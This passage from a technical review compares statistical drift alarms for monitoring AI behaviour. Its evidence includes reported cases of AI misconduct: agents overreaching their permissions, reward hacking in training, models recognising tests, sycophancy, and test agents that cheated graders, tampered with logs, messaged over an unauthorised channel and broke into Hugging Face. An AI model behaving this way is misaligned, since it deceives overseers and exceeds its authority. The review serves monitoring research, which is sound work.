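| 0.237σ | 0.105 | 29 | 10.0 | 8.7 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 0.56σ | 0.25 | 12 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 4.4 |
| 1σ | 0.44 | 7 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The fourth row is close to the ramp in the running example. At that speed, EWMA detects the drift in about eight days, about two days sooner than the single-reading limit. Both leave around three weeks before the action threshold.

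With slow drifts the gain is much larger. At 0.01σ per reading, EWMA fires six weeks before the single-reading limit, though the action threshold is still almost two years away when either one fires. The earlier alarm spares users several weeks of slightly worse behaviour, but it hardly affects whether the team has time to respond. The gain is small with fast drifts. At 1σ per reading, the violation rate goes from 2% to 5% in a week, and all the charts take three to four days to fire.

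CUSUM performs much like EWMA. Knoth's *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* reproduces results by Zou and colleagues in which three CUSUM designs took 14.2 to 15.4 readings to detect a drift of 0.1σ, and three EWMA designs took 13.8 to 15.5. These charts detect only rises and give a false alarm about once in 1,730 readings. The settings matter more than the choice of chart. A CUSUM with k = 0.25 detects a drift of 0.01σ in 57 readings, compared with 69 for k = 0.75, but at 0.1σ the chart with k = 0.75 is about one reading faster.

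All these averages assume that the drift begins with the first reading. This assumption has made other charts look better than they are, but it makes little difference for EWMA. In Knoth's simulations with λ = 0.1, the EWMA chart detected a drift of 0.1σ in 13.0 readings when the drift began with the first reading and in 12.8 when it began with the 51st.

### Rules and charts designed for trends

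The trend rule, which signals after a run of steadily rising or falling readings, is poor at detecting actual trends. Anhøj and Olesen tested it in *Run Charts Revisited* (2014) on simulated health-care data, with 1,000 charts for each length from 2 to 100 points. They compared it with two rules based on the median. The shift rule signals when too many readings in a row fall on the same side of the median, and the crossings rule when the line crosses the median too few times. On a chart of 20 readings, the shift rule signals at more than seven in a row and the crossings rule at fewer than six crossings. Anhøj and Olesen set the limits so that each rule would wrongly signal on about 5% of charts with no change.

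With a drift of 0.3σ per reading, somewhat faster than in the running example, the two median rules detected almost every drift within 20 readings. The trend rule had signalled on only about 20% of charts after 100 readings, when the average had moved by about 30 standard deviations. At that drift, each reading exceeds the previous one only 58% of the time, so long unbroken runs stay rare however far the level has moved. Anhøj and Olesen called the trend rule "virtually useless" for detecting linear drift, noted that earlier research had also found it ineffective, and recommended that hospitals stop using it.

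This is strong evidence against one crude rate alarm, but a fitted slope would do much better because it uses the sizes of the changes as well as their order. The simulations also favored the median rules by supplying the true median from before the drift.

*Run length comparisons of shewhart x̄ charts and most powerful test charts* (2001) compares ordinary control charts with charts built around the most powerful statistical tests for a shift, a trend, or both. The two kinds performed almost identically, a result described as surprising in the abstract. Ordinary charts with extra run rules performed better than either for small shifts and trends, but slightly worse for large ones. The purpose-built charts were still of Shewhart's type, so these results are of little help in judging charts that accumulate evidence over many readings.

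Rules that look back over more readings can help detect very slow drifts. In *Extending zone rules to detect process drift*, Divoky and Rothermel (2009) simulated drifts of 0.0003σ to 0.03σ per reading and tested 613 rules alongside the usual three-sigma limit. Each rule signals when enough recent readings fall in a given zone of the chart. Many rules detected drift sooner, but most of the gain came with more false alarms. After Divoky and Rothermel adjusted for the false alarms, only 13 rules improved sensitivity by more than 10%, and those rules looked back over longer stretches. The fastest simulated drift corresponds to 0.013 points a day in the running example, so the results apply to deterioration over many months.

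Among methods that estimate a slope, the linear-trend likelihood-ratio chart has the best results. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* (Zou, Liu and Wang, 2009) compared it with CUSUM, EWMA, a generalised EWMA and a likelihood-ratio chart designed for steps. When false alarms are very rare, the linear-trend chart performs best overall on linear drifts. At practical false-alarm rates, it and the generalised EWMA gave the best-balanced protection against drifts of different speeds in simulations. *The Design of GLR Control Charts for Process Monitoring*, a dissertation, also reports that when the change is linear, the trend version beats the step version over a wide range of drift rates and estimates the start date more accurately.

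This result partly supports rate alarms, since a chart that looks for a slope detects ramps well. But its line has to start at the baseline, so it needs the same stable history as a CUSUM. It also has to check many possible start dates. *Online jump and kink detection in segmented linear regression* (2025) describes a growing emphasis on methods that save computing time and memory, though neither should be a concern with one score a day.

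Likelihood-ratio charts can also fail when their assumptions don't match the data. In Itkin's tests on hallucinations, a likelihood-ratio CUSUM that looked for a shift of unknown direction in the raw features caught 2% of them at one false alarm per 100 tokens, while a CUSUM that used a fixed combination of the same features caught 34%. Itkin's explanation is that the onset of a hallucination doesn't shift the average of those features. The tests involved sudden changes rather than steady drift, but they show that a more flexible chart can miss many more events on real model output.

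Other charts smooth the readings more than once. A double EWMA applies a second EWMA to the output of the first, and a triple EWMA applies a third. Some researchers have proposed double EWMA charts for detecting linear drift. Knoth and colleagues argue that the repeated smoothing wrongly gives some older readings more weight than the newest one. With λ = 0.1, a double EWMA gives today's reading a weight of 1% and the readings from eight and nine days ago 3.9% each.

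One study found that comparisons favouring double EWMA charts had often used the same λ for both single and double charts, which gives the single chart a shorter memory. When the smoothing was matched, the two were about equally fast at detecting a change at the start of monitoring. For a later step of about 1.1σ, with one false alarm per 200 readings, the single EWMA took 8.4 readings to detect the change, the double 10.3 and the triple 12.6. These figures are for steps, so they don't prove that double smoothing is worse on a ramp, but they give a team little reason to try it.

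A fitted slope is still useful after an alarm because it estimates how fast things are getting worse. Cho and Lee (2002) compared least squares, CUSUM and exponential smoothing as ways to estimate a trend in *Comparison of Linear Trend on Control Charts*. Least squares did well in general. CUSUM was the most sensitive to outliers, and they recommended exponential smoothing when extreme errors are common. A team could therefore use an accumulating chart to raise the alarm and report the least-squares slope alongside it.

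### The ethical-entropy alarm

The rate alarm in Fadli's entropy monitor does not account for sampling noise. Its limit is a change of 0.001 nats between consecutive samples of 50 replies, while well-aligned models have an entropy of about 0.12 nats.

Suppose such a model gives a helpful, aligned reply 97.5% of the time and a reply from one other category 2.5% of the time. Its entropy is then 0.117 nats. A sample of 50 replies contains 1.25 of the less common kind on average, but the actual number varies:

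| Less common replies in 50 | Probability | Measured entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28% | 0 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.098 |
| 2 | 23% | 0.168 |
| 3 | 9% | 0.227 |
| 4 or more | 4% | 0.279 or more |

If one reply falls in a different category, the measured entropy nearly always changes by at least 0.04 nats, which is 40 times the limit. The alarm therefore stays off only when two successive samples contain the same number of less common replies. This happens 27% of the time, so the alarm fires on about 73% of steps even when the model has not changed. The difference between successive entropy measurements has a standard deviation of about 0.115 nats, more than 100 times the limit. Fadli's algorithm also sets the previous entropy to zero at the start, so the first prompt triggers an alarm 72% of the time.

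Collecting more replies makes false alarms more frequent at first, because exact ties become rarer. With 100 replies per prompt, as in Fadli's experiments, the alarm would fire on about 81% of steps. The monitor would need nearly 6 million replies per prompt for 0.001 nats to equal three standard deviations of a single difference. Each alarm also triggers retraining, so a stable model would be retrained after roughly three prompts out of four.

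The alarm would also be little help in detecting real drift. Without noise, the rise of about 0.0007 nats a step in Fadli's chatbot case study would never reach the limit. With noise, a model at the case study's starting entropy of 0.32 nats would set off the alarm on about 87% of steps, again assuming two categories. The operator would see frequent alarms from both the drifting model and the stable one.

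Fadli's algorithm could be repaired by fitting a line to the entropy of 100 successive prompts. The algorithm lists a window of 100 interactions and an entropy threshold of 0.2 nats among its inputs, but the published steps use neither. Sampling noise would give the fitted slope a standard error of about 0.0003 nats per step, so the limit of 0.001 would be about 3.5 standard errors, which is a reasonable setting. Fadli estimates that sampling accounts for 78% of the variance, and including the other sources of noise would still leave the limit above three standard errors. Applying the unused threshold to single readings would work less well, because the stable model would exceed 0.2 nats on about 13% of prompts.

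Even the repaired alarm would need comparable prompts, because the published procedure compares the replies to one prompt with the replies to the next, and some prompts produce more varied replies than others. Replies to a borderline request that the model refuses half the time could have an entropy of 0.69 nats, while replies to a simple factual question have almost none. Moving from one prompt to the other would look like a large change in the model's values, so the team would have to repeat a fixed set of prompts and track the average entropy of the replies.

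## Whether AI behaviour changes gradually or suddenly

In the running example, the violation rate ramps up gradually, so every alarm has weeks to detect the rise. If the rate instead jumps from 2% to 5% overnight, the harm starts that day, and no alarm on that series can give any lead time. The value of a rate alarm therefore depends on whether AI behaviour changes gradually or suddenly in practice.

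Researchers use the word "drift" for several things, so the term doesn't establish whether AI behaviour changes gradually or suddenly. Nicholson, for example, uses it for differences between repeated runs of the same prompt, which involve no change over time. Better evidence comes from deployed products, agent runs, training runs and a major security incident.

### Updates and faults in deployed products

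A deployed model's parameters usually stay fixed between updates, so large changes in its behaviour tend to happen on the dates of updates. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found big differences on some tasks. This was early evidence that a service can change while keeping its name, but two snapshots can't show how behaviour changed between them.

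According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear to staff, who changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. A daily score would have produced only three or four readings between the start of the release and the decision to act, too few to calculate a useful slope.

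OpenAI also had no such score, because none of its deployment tests tracked sycophancy. Its general behaviour tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, so an alarm on falling user approval probably wouldn't have fired. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that affected only part of the traffic. On 5 August 2025, one bug began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. Deployments on 25 and 26 August introduced two more bugs, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.

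Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. User complaints rose, but at first staff couldn't distinguish them from normal variation. By late August the complaints had become frequent and persistent enough to prompt an investigation. This gives some support for watching trends, though the trend became clear only about three weeks after the first bug. Complaints also spiked on 29 August, the day the routing fault began to spread, but staff didn't immediately connect the spike to the fault.

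The running example shows how hard the first fault would have been to detect. Suppose the test prompts passed through the same servers, and one misrouted prompt in ten produced a violation that wouldn't otherwise have occurred. With 0.8% of prompts misrouted, the violation rate would rise from 2% to 2.08%, an increase of less than a fifth of a standard deviation of the daily score. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 would take about 230 days on average to detect that increase, and the fault grew much worse after 24 days. A 13-day slope alarm would almost certainly miss it too. With 16% of prompts misrouted, the rate would be 3.6%, above the ordinary control limit.

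A team could detect such a fault much more easily by scoring the affected requests separately. If a fault affects a share x of traffic, the ratio of its effect to the noise is 1/√x times as large in those requests as in all traffic, or about 11 times for a share of 0.8%. In the example, the daily excess would be about two standard deviations instead of a fifth of one, although a group of eight prompts a day would need limits based on exact probabilities. The team would also need to be tracking the right groups in advance, such as server types, regions and software versions.

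A staged release can also make a sudden change look gradual. Suppose a new version has a violation rate of 5%, compared with 2% for the old one, and the team moves 10% of users to it each day. The overall rate rises by 0.3 percentage points a day for ten days, but that slope depends on the release schedule, and the new version's rate was 5% from the first day. Comparing the two versions directly would show the difference sooner than fitting a slope to the overall rate.

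### Steps that look like a ramp

Separate steps can also combine into what looks like a steady decline. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent in March and April 2026 to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March | 10 April |
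| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 April | 20 April |

Each change affected different users at different times, and together they looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". Extrapolating from a trend is unreliable when the next change depends on what engineers release. The next two changes, on 7 and 10 April, were fixes, but a line fitted to quality scores from late February to early April would probably have sloped downwards and predicted further decline.

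Anthropic's evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. A broader set later showed that the instruction to keep replies short had lowered scores by 3%. InfoQ (2026) describes an outside audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had shifted from researching code before changing it to making edits sooner. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of her findings, but they suggest that measuring how the agent worked could have revealed a change that did not show up in the test scores.

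Faults in the systems that run a model can be far more abrupt. On 12 February, a routine deployment cut successful ChatGPT requests by about 35% within five minutes, according to OpenAI's status report (2026). The service recovered within 20 minutes. In August, GPT-5.6 Terra gave intermittent malformed replies for about 10 hours, according to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026). Even hourly scores would be too infrequent for a slope alarm to catch the February fault in time.

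Another measure sometimes changes before the error rate does. OpenAI attributes errors on 10 February 2026 to a group of servers that hadn't regained full capacity after an earlier reallocation. Errors rose only when morning demand exceeded what the servers could handle, so an alarm on spare capacity might have given earlier warning.

### A habit that grew over several releases

The best-documented gradual change in a deployed product is fairly harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and similar creatures in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, rose by more with GPT-5.4, and rose again with GPT-5.5.

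OpenAI traced its models' habit of mentioning goblins to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so its responses averaged about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. Training then spread the habit beyond that personality. As mentions increased in samples with the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without those instructions. Some of the models' outputs also became training data for later models, which reinforced the habit.

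This growth was gradual over months, but much of it reached users through new releases. A team that compares each release only with the previous one could accept every increase. In the running example, ten releases that each added 0.3 percentage points would raise the violation rate from 2% to 5%, even though each increase is smaller than one standard deviation of a daily score. So when a team restarts a CUSUM after an update, it should keep the original baseline unless it has deliberately accepted the new level.

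A slope fitted over several releases could also reveal such a climb, but only if someone is measuring the right thing. OpenAI began counting uses of the word "goblin" only because a safety researcher had noticed a few and asked for the word to be included in a check.

### Overreach within an agent's run

An agent that works for many steps might exceed its permissions slightly at first and more seriously later. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, tested this kind of overreach with 648 tasks, each offering a tempting but unauthorised shortcut alongside a permitted way to finish. They recorded 25,207 runs across 13 models. Nobody attacked or misled the agents. The more capable models overreached in 43% to 61% of runs, even though 86% of the tasks had at least one successful run without overreach.

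Different kinds of overreach were most common at different points in a run, where 0 is the first tool call and 1 is the last action:

| Overreach | Example | Most common position |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Reading private records the task doesn't require | 0.2–0.5 |
| Scope | Doing more than the user requested | 0.6–0.8 |
| Time | Continuing after the task should have ended | 0.6–0.8 |
| Tool | Using a tool outside the agent's permissions | After 0.7 |

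This order comes from pooling thousands of runs, so it does not by itself show that individual agents escalate. If they did, agents that took too much data early would be much more likely to overreach in other ways later. The correlations between data overreach and the other kinds were only 0.11 to 0.15, so data overreach explains about 1–2% of the variation in each of the others. The tasks also influence the order, because each temptation to overreach appears in the result of an earlier, permitted step.

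Each violation in the study was a single tool call, so an agent could go from full compliance to a violation in one step, as in *SafetyDrift*. A monitor also can't determine during a run whether the agent is 20% or 70% of the way through, because the run's total length isn't known until it ends.

The task was a better guide to whether an agent would overreach. For the three models that overreached most, tasks that led to overreach at least once did so in 83–86% of attempts on average. This favours checking proposed actions against the task's permissions. Cao and colleagues suggest limiting data gathering early in a run and checking later whether the task is complete. They designed their tasks to tempt agents, so the results don't show how often overreach happens in ordinary use.

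*Agent Drift* is the main source for the idea that agents deteriorate slowly at first and then faster. All of its results come from simulations or theoretical analysis. It models 847 workflows and combines 12 measures, such as tool use and agreement between agents, into a stability index where 1 is perfectly stable. In the simulation, the index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions over the first 100, and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400.

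The index fell by a total of 0.54 over those two stretches alone, yet its four groups of measures fell by only 45–46% over 500 interactions. A weighted average can't fall further than all of its parts, so these figures can't describe the same average workflow.

The paper's own alarm is based on the level of the index, not its rate of change or acceleration. It fires when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions. If the index started at 0.94, the average for the simulation's control group, and fell at the early rate, it would drop below 0.75 after about 120 interactions. The alarm would then fire by about interaction 250, even if the windows didn't overlap. The simulated decline speeds up only after about interaction 300, so the alarm would fire before the acceleration began.

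Real conversations may still deteriorate over many turns, as the collapse of accuracy in Şenol's 100-turn dialogues suggests.

### Reward hacking during training

Training suits a rate alarm better because the model changes at every step, developers can score many outputs, and they can pause the run before anyone uses the model. Most of the evidence concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its outputs, and reward hacking, in which it earns high scores without doing the intended task.

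In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models on programming problems with a flawed set of tests. A model could pass, for example, by returning an object that compares as equal to any answer. The pass rate on the flawed tests climbed to 86%, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. The share of hacks rose to about 65% over the last 60 steps, so in this experiment the change was gradual enough to give an alarm time to work.

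Another measure gave earlier warning. At each checkpoint, Beigi and colleagues asked the model whether a given solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how someone might exploit the tests. Two other models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The score crossed its limit near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking began near step 164. It also predicted later hacking while the visible hacking rate was still low. The earlier warning came from tracking the level of a better-chosen measure rather than the slope of the hacking rate.

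*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) also reports that hacking tends to emerge gradually before it dominates. Its detector uses gradients, which describe how training on a given response would adjust the model's parameters. On a set of mathematics problems, the detector reliably identified hacks from the earliest checkpoints, while hacking became dominant at step 20. In the early steps, two other detectors scored at most 53% and 43% on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The gradient detector judges responses the model has already produced, so its advantage is recognising hacks while they are still rare.

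Some papers date the "onset" of hacking to a single step, which can make a gradual change sound sudden. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) smooths two signals: the gap between the flawed reward and a clean one, and the frequency of the shortcut among high-scoring outputs. For each of 12 pairs of thresholds, it finds the first step at which both signals exceed their thresholds, then takes the most common step as the onset. Onset times varied widely. Shortcuts involving tone or particular words tended to appear early, and self-praise later.

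A low rate of hacking before training offers little reassurance, because a model that rarely hacks at first may discover an exploit and quickly come to use it often. *SimHack* (2026) studies the training step at which half of a model's outputs are hacks, and finds that models with a higher starting rate don't necessarily reach that step sooner. Changing the learning rate, the order of the tasks or the number of sampled outputs can also shift that step, even with the same starting model. A forecast based on how quickly hacking grew in an earlier run may therefore be badly wrong.

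*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, states that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. Some signs are gradual, such as a fall in the variety of the model's word choices, measured as entropy, from about 0.4 towards less than 0.05. Others are sudden, such as a spike in the size of the gradients or in the model's distance from its starting version. The guide recommends fixing a limit for each measure before the run, which mostly amounts to setting level alarms on several early-warning measures. Its lead times are a practitioner's rule of thumb, and a team would need to count false alarms on healthy runs before relying on them.

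### An alarm on accelerating growth

Reward hacking that feeds on its own success should favour rate and acceleration alarms more than a steady ramp does. Suppose a team scores 1,000 outputs at every training step, and 1% of them are hacks. The odds of a hack then begin to double every ten steps, so hacking reaches 50% at step 67. With the noise removed, the alarms fire at these steps:

| Alarm | Step | Hacking rate | Steps before 50% |
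|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5) | 8 | 1.7% | 59 |
| Slope over 13 steps | 9 | 1.9% | 58 |
| Control limit (1.94%) | 10 | 2.0% | 57 |
| Acceleration over 13 steps | 47 | 21% | 20 |

The slope and acceleration alarms use limits of three standard errors. Although the growth is accelerating, the acceleration alarm fires last because the curve bends too little at first to stand out from the noise. A longer window would help if the run had a long stable period beforehand. The other three methods fire within two steps of one another, so the choice between them matters much less than whether the team can recognise a hack.

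Behaviour can also change during training in ways that make other measures less reliable. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness (signs that a model recognises a test) rose from 2% to 20.6% during an OpenAI reinforcement-learning run. These two figures don't show whether the rise was gradual or sudden, so we can't tell from them whether a rate alarm would have helped. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, growing awareness could make its measured violation rate fall while its behaviour outside tests stays the same.

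### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. It describes about 1,200 agents running in separate sandboxes. Within four hours, the agents had developed a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent several days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting the cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs.

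UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, which reposts METR's summary, reports that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents later joined the attack. The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI dates the attack to 11 to 13 July.

The obvious measure to monitor was the number of messages, which averaged about 10,000 a day. A weekly total can't show whether traffic rose steadily or jumped, but that hardly matters here, because the agents were supposed to be isolated and no messages were acceptable. An alarm on the first message would have fired before anyone could estimate a rate of change, and possibly days before the attack.

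METR's summary also mentions earlier incidents during training. If those were similar but smaller breaches, they would have been a reason to tighten the agents' isolation, whether or not they were becoming more frequent.

### Matching the alarm to the change

When a step change comes with a planned release, the team knows the date and can test before users are affected. If the team in the running example ran 9,000 prompts on the new version before release, a rate of 2.44% would be three standard errors above the baseline. A test with that threshold would catch a true rise to 2.44% about half the time, and larger rises more often.

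Unplanned faults still need continuous monitoring, preferably with separate charts for different servers and versions. A limit on single readings detects large step changes, and a chart that accumulates deviations detects small ones. Where a single action could do serious harm, monitoring needs to assess the agent's current state and next action.

Rate alarms are most useful when behaviour changes gradually and there is no trustworthy baseline, such as during a training run that uses a new method. They also suit slow growth over several releases, unless the team has kept comparable scores from the start and can use a cumulative chart instead.

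## Tests of whether trend alarms give useful warning

In calculations, accumulating charts perform better than slope alarms when a metric changes at a steady rate, but real metrics may not change steadily, and their noise may not be independent from day to day. The best test would run a slope alarm and a level alarm on the same AI metric and compare the results. No researchers appear to have published such a trial in 2025 or 2026.

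Some monitors combine slopes with other signals, so good results wouldn't show that the slopes were responsible. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) describes an agent's run using 19 features of how its confidence changes from step to step, 14 of the first and last steps, and 10 of how steady the confidence is. By default, *Peak + Accumulation* gives repetition more weight than rising risk. If the user keeps sending nearly the same message, it adds 0.7 to the risk score, which is enough to block the request. That weighting reflects earlier research suggesting that multi-turn attacks work about as well as retrying a single attack. If so, many attacks may have no gradual rise to detect.

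The closest evidence comes from language models and hospitals. Tests of early warning on language models used level alarms and accumulating charts. In hospitals, researchers have run slope and level alarms on the same patients.

### A test with 100-turn conversations

Şenol's CDR-Stream dialogues are the strictest test of early warning in AI conversations. At each turn, the user reports events such as deliveries or payments and asks about the current totals. A program calculates the exact answer. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each went through 30 dialogues of 100 turns.

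Accuracy could fall because later questions are harder, so Şenol calibrated question difficulty for each model and scheduled it in advance. Difficulty stayed the same in two of the five schedules. In the other three, it rose suddenly at turn 51, rose in two stages at turns 34 and 68, or rose at turn 34 and fell back at turn 67. Şenol also ran every dialogue in two forms, one in which the model saw the whole conversation so far and one in which it saw only the latest message and a correct summary of the current totals.

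With the full conversation, accuracy averaged about 0.6 over turns 1 to 5 but about 0.1 from turn 21 onwards, even when the questions stayed easy. With the summary, accuracy in the easy dialogues was still 0.82 to 0.86 over turns 21 to 100. The dialogues with the full conversation therefore contained a large, real decline for a monitor to detect.

Şenol scored six qualities of each reply. Accuracy, robustness to rewording and efficiency all depend on knowing the right answer, which a deployed system usually doesn't. The other three can be calculated without it. Consistency is the agreement among repeated answers to the same question, coherence is the absence of contradictions between steps of reasoning, and stability is the similarity in wording of repeated replies. For GPT-4o-mini with the full conversation, the scores changed as follows:

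| Measure | Start of dialogue | End of dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Consistency | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Stability | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Most of the fall in consistency came after accuracy had already collapsed. Between turns 6 and 15, consistency rose while accuracy halved. Şenol's explanation is that a model with the wrong total in its context can reason from it coherently and repeat the same wrong answer. Şenol didn't test slope alarms, but these figures count against using them on consistency, which rose during the collapse, or on stability, which rose as the model got worse. The evidence on both measures comes from GPT-4o-mini alone, because Şenol's budget didn't cover repeated answers from the other two models.

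The monitors ran one of five detectors (CUSUM, EWMA, Page–Hinkley, DDM or ADWIN) on the moving average of each measure. Şenol set the detectors' limits on the dialogues with constant difficulty, aiming for false alarms in at most 5% of those dialogues. No signal passed Şenol's strict test for an early warning, which requires a signal to beat the alarm on accuracy in more than one model without extra false alarms.

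One reason was that, with the full conversation, accuracy collapsed even in the baseline dialogues, which were supposed to represent normal behaviour. For accuracy, most combinations of settings had no limit that met the 5% target. The other measures detected at most 11% of the scheduled changes in difficulty within 33 turns.

The dialogues with summaries removed this problem, but the monitors still did badly. Şenol developed rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama and Gemma. A CUSUM on accuracy detected 6 of 18 scheduled changes for Llama and 1 of 18 for Gemma. A limit on coherence fired in 11 of those dialogues for Llama and 16 for Gemma, but it also fired in 6 and 3, respectively, of the 12 dialogues in which the difficulty hadn't changed.

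The monitor missed changes partly because of its design. It had to fill a 20-turn window and then ignored the next 20 values, so it couldn't fire before turn 40, six turns after the first scheduled change. In a later check, Şenol removed this delay by running CUSUM on individual turns and using turns 1 to 30 as the baseline. The coherence alarm then detected 5 of the 18 changes for GPT-4o-mini, 5 for Llama and 8 for Gemma. When coherence and accuracy both set off alarms, coherence was first in three of five dialogues for GPT-4o-mini, neither of two for Llama and one of seven for Gemma. Testing only GPT-4o-mini might therefore have suggested that coherence gives early warning.

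### How much one conversation can reveal

Even a good measure may be too noisy to give a warning within a single conversation. Şenol calculated the smallest fall in accuracy that a monitor could reliably detect by averaging W turns from each of m dialogues. If accuracy falls from p₀ to p₁, and σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after, the fall must satisfy

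p₀ − p₁ ≥ (1.645σ₀ + 0.84σ₁) / √(mW)

where σ = √(p(1 − p)). The two constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. The formula covers one check of the average, so a monitor that checks every turn needs a stricter limit. Şenol also simulated the actual detectors. With a starting accuracy of 0.8 and a 20-turn window, the smallest detectable falls were:

| Dialogues combined | Formula, one check | Formula, 67 checks | Simulated detectors |
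|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 | About 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

The scheduled changes lowered accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.3, so a single dialogue was too short to reveal them reliably. A CUSUM on groups of six dialogues worked better, detecting all three types of scheduled change for both Llama and Gemma. However, each model had only two unchanged groups on which to measure false alarms, and one of these four groups set off an alarm. Even for a model with no alarms in its two groups, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence.

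A slope alarm would have the same difficulty, although in principle it suits this collapse well because the decline starts at the first turn and leaves no stable baseline for other methods. A fall in accuracy from 0.6 to 0.1 over 20 turns averages 0.025 a turn. A single right-or-wrong answer has a standard deviation of about 0.49 at the start, which gives a 20-turn slope a standard error of 0.019, so the collapse is only 1.3 standard errors. A steady decline would reach three standard errors only if accuracy fell by more than 1.0 over the window, which is impossible.

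Combining six dialogues would bring the slope to 3.2 standard errors, enough to trigger an alarm. But accuracy would already be close to 0.1 by the time the 20-turn window was full. The team would also need to know the right answers, and it could then see without a trend alarm that most replies were wrong.

These were fairly small, older models. A stronger one, Gemma 4 31B, answered even the hardest calibration questions too accurately to be included, so newer systems may not collapse in this way. The limits on detection would still apply, because they depend on the number of scored answers and the size of the fall. In this study, giving the model a correct record of the totals helped far more than any of the alarms.

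### Early warning of other AI failures

In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied a failure with a clear starting point, in which a language model begins repeating itself and continues until it runs out of tokens. They allowed each monitor to raise an alarm on 5% of healthy responses, then measured whether its first alarm came before the repetition began. The monitors set limits on a score's level, not its slope.

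The most successful monitors were small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity. Their median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition began on Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but after it began on Mistral-7B. Six simpler measures, including recent repetition and the model's confidence in its words, gave early warning little more often than random alarms with the same false-alarm rate.

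The comparison with random alarms matters because even a useless monitor can fire before a failure by chance, especially if the failure starts near the end of a long response. Common measures of accuracy also hide differences in timing. De Negri and colleagues trained classifiers on different layers of the Apertus network, and all of them distinguished failed responses from healthy ones at least 96% of the time. But the classifier on the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before the repetition as the one on the worst layer. A team could therefore choose a monitor with an excellent overall score that gives almost no warning.

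Some monitors detect a problem only when it reaches the action threshold. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) studies models that start to misbehave more broadly after extra training on a narrow task. It sets the threshold at a 6% rate of misaligned behaviour, and its monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate reaches that level. In the 24 runs where both the predicted and the observed rate crossed 6%, the alarm came early in 4, at the crossing in 16 and late in 4, so the median lead time was zero. All five false alarms occurred in runs that later crossed the threshold, so they could also count as early warnings.

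For AI agents, the useful signal may come late in a run. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence predicted failure poorly halfway through a task and better near the end. A slope alarm that relied on the late change in confidence would leave little time to intervene.

### Slope and level alarms on the same patients

Hospitals have dealt with this problem for longer, because a patient's heart rate or breathing often changes before a serious complication. *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring* (van Rossum, Vlaskamp and colleagues, 2021) compared slope and level alarms on recordings from 39 surgical patients in Amsterdam. A wireless patch measured heart rate, breathing rate and temperature every two minutes. The patients had 18 complications during monitoring, including pneumonia and leaks from surgical joins.

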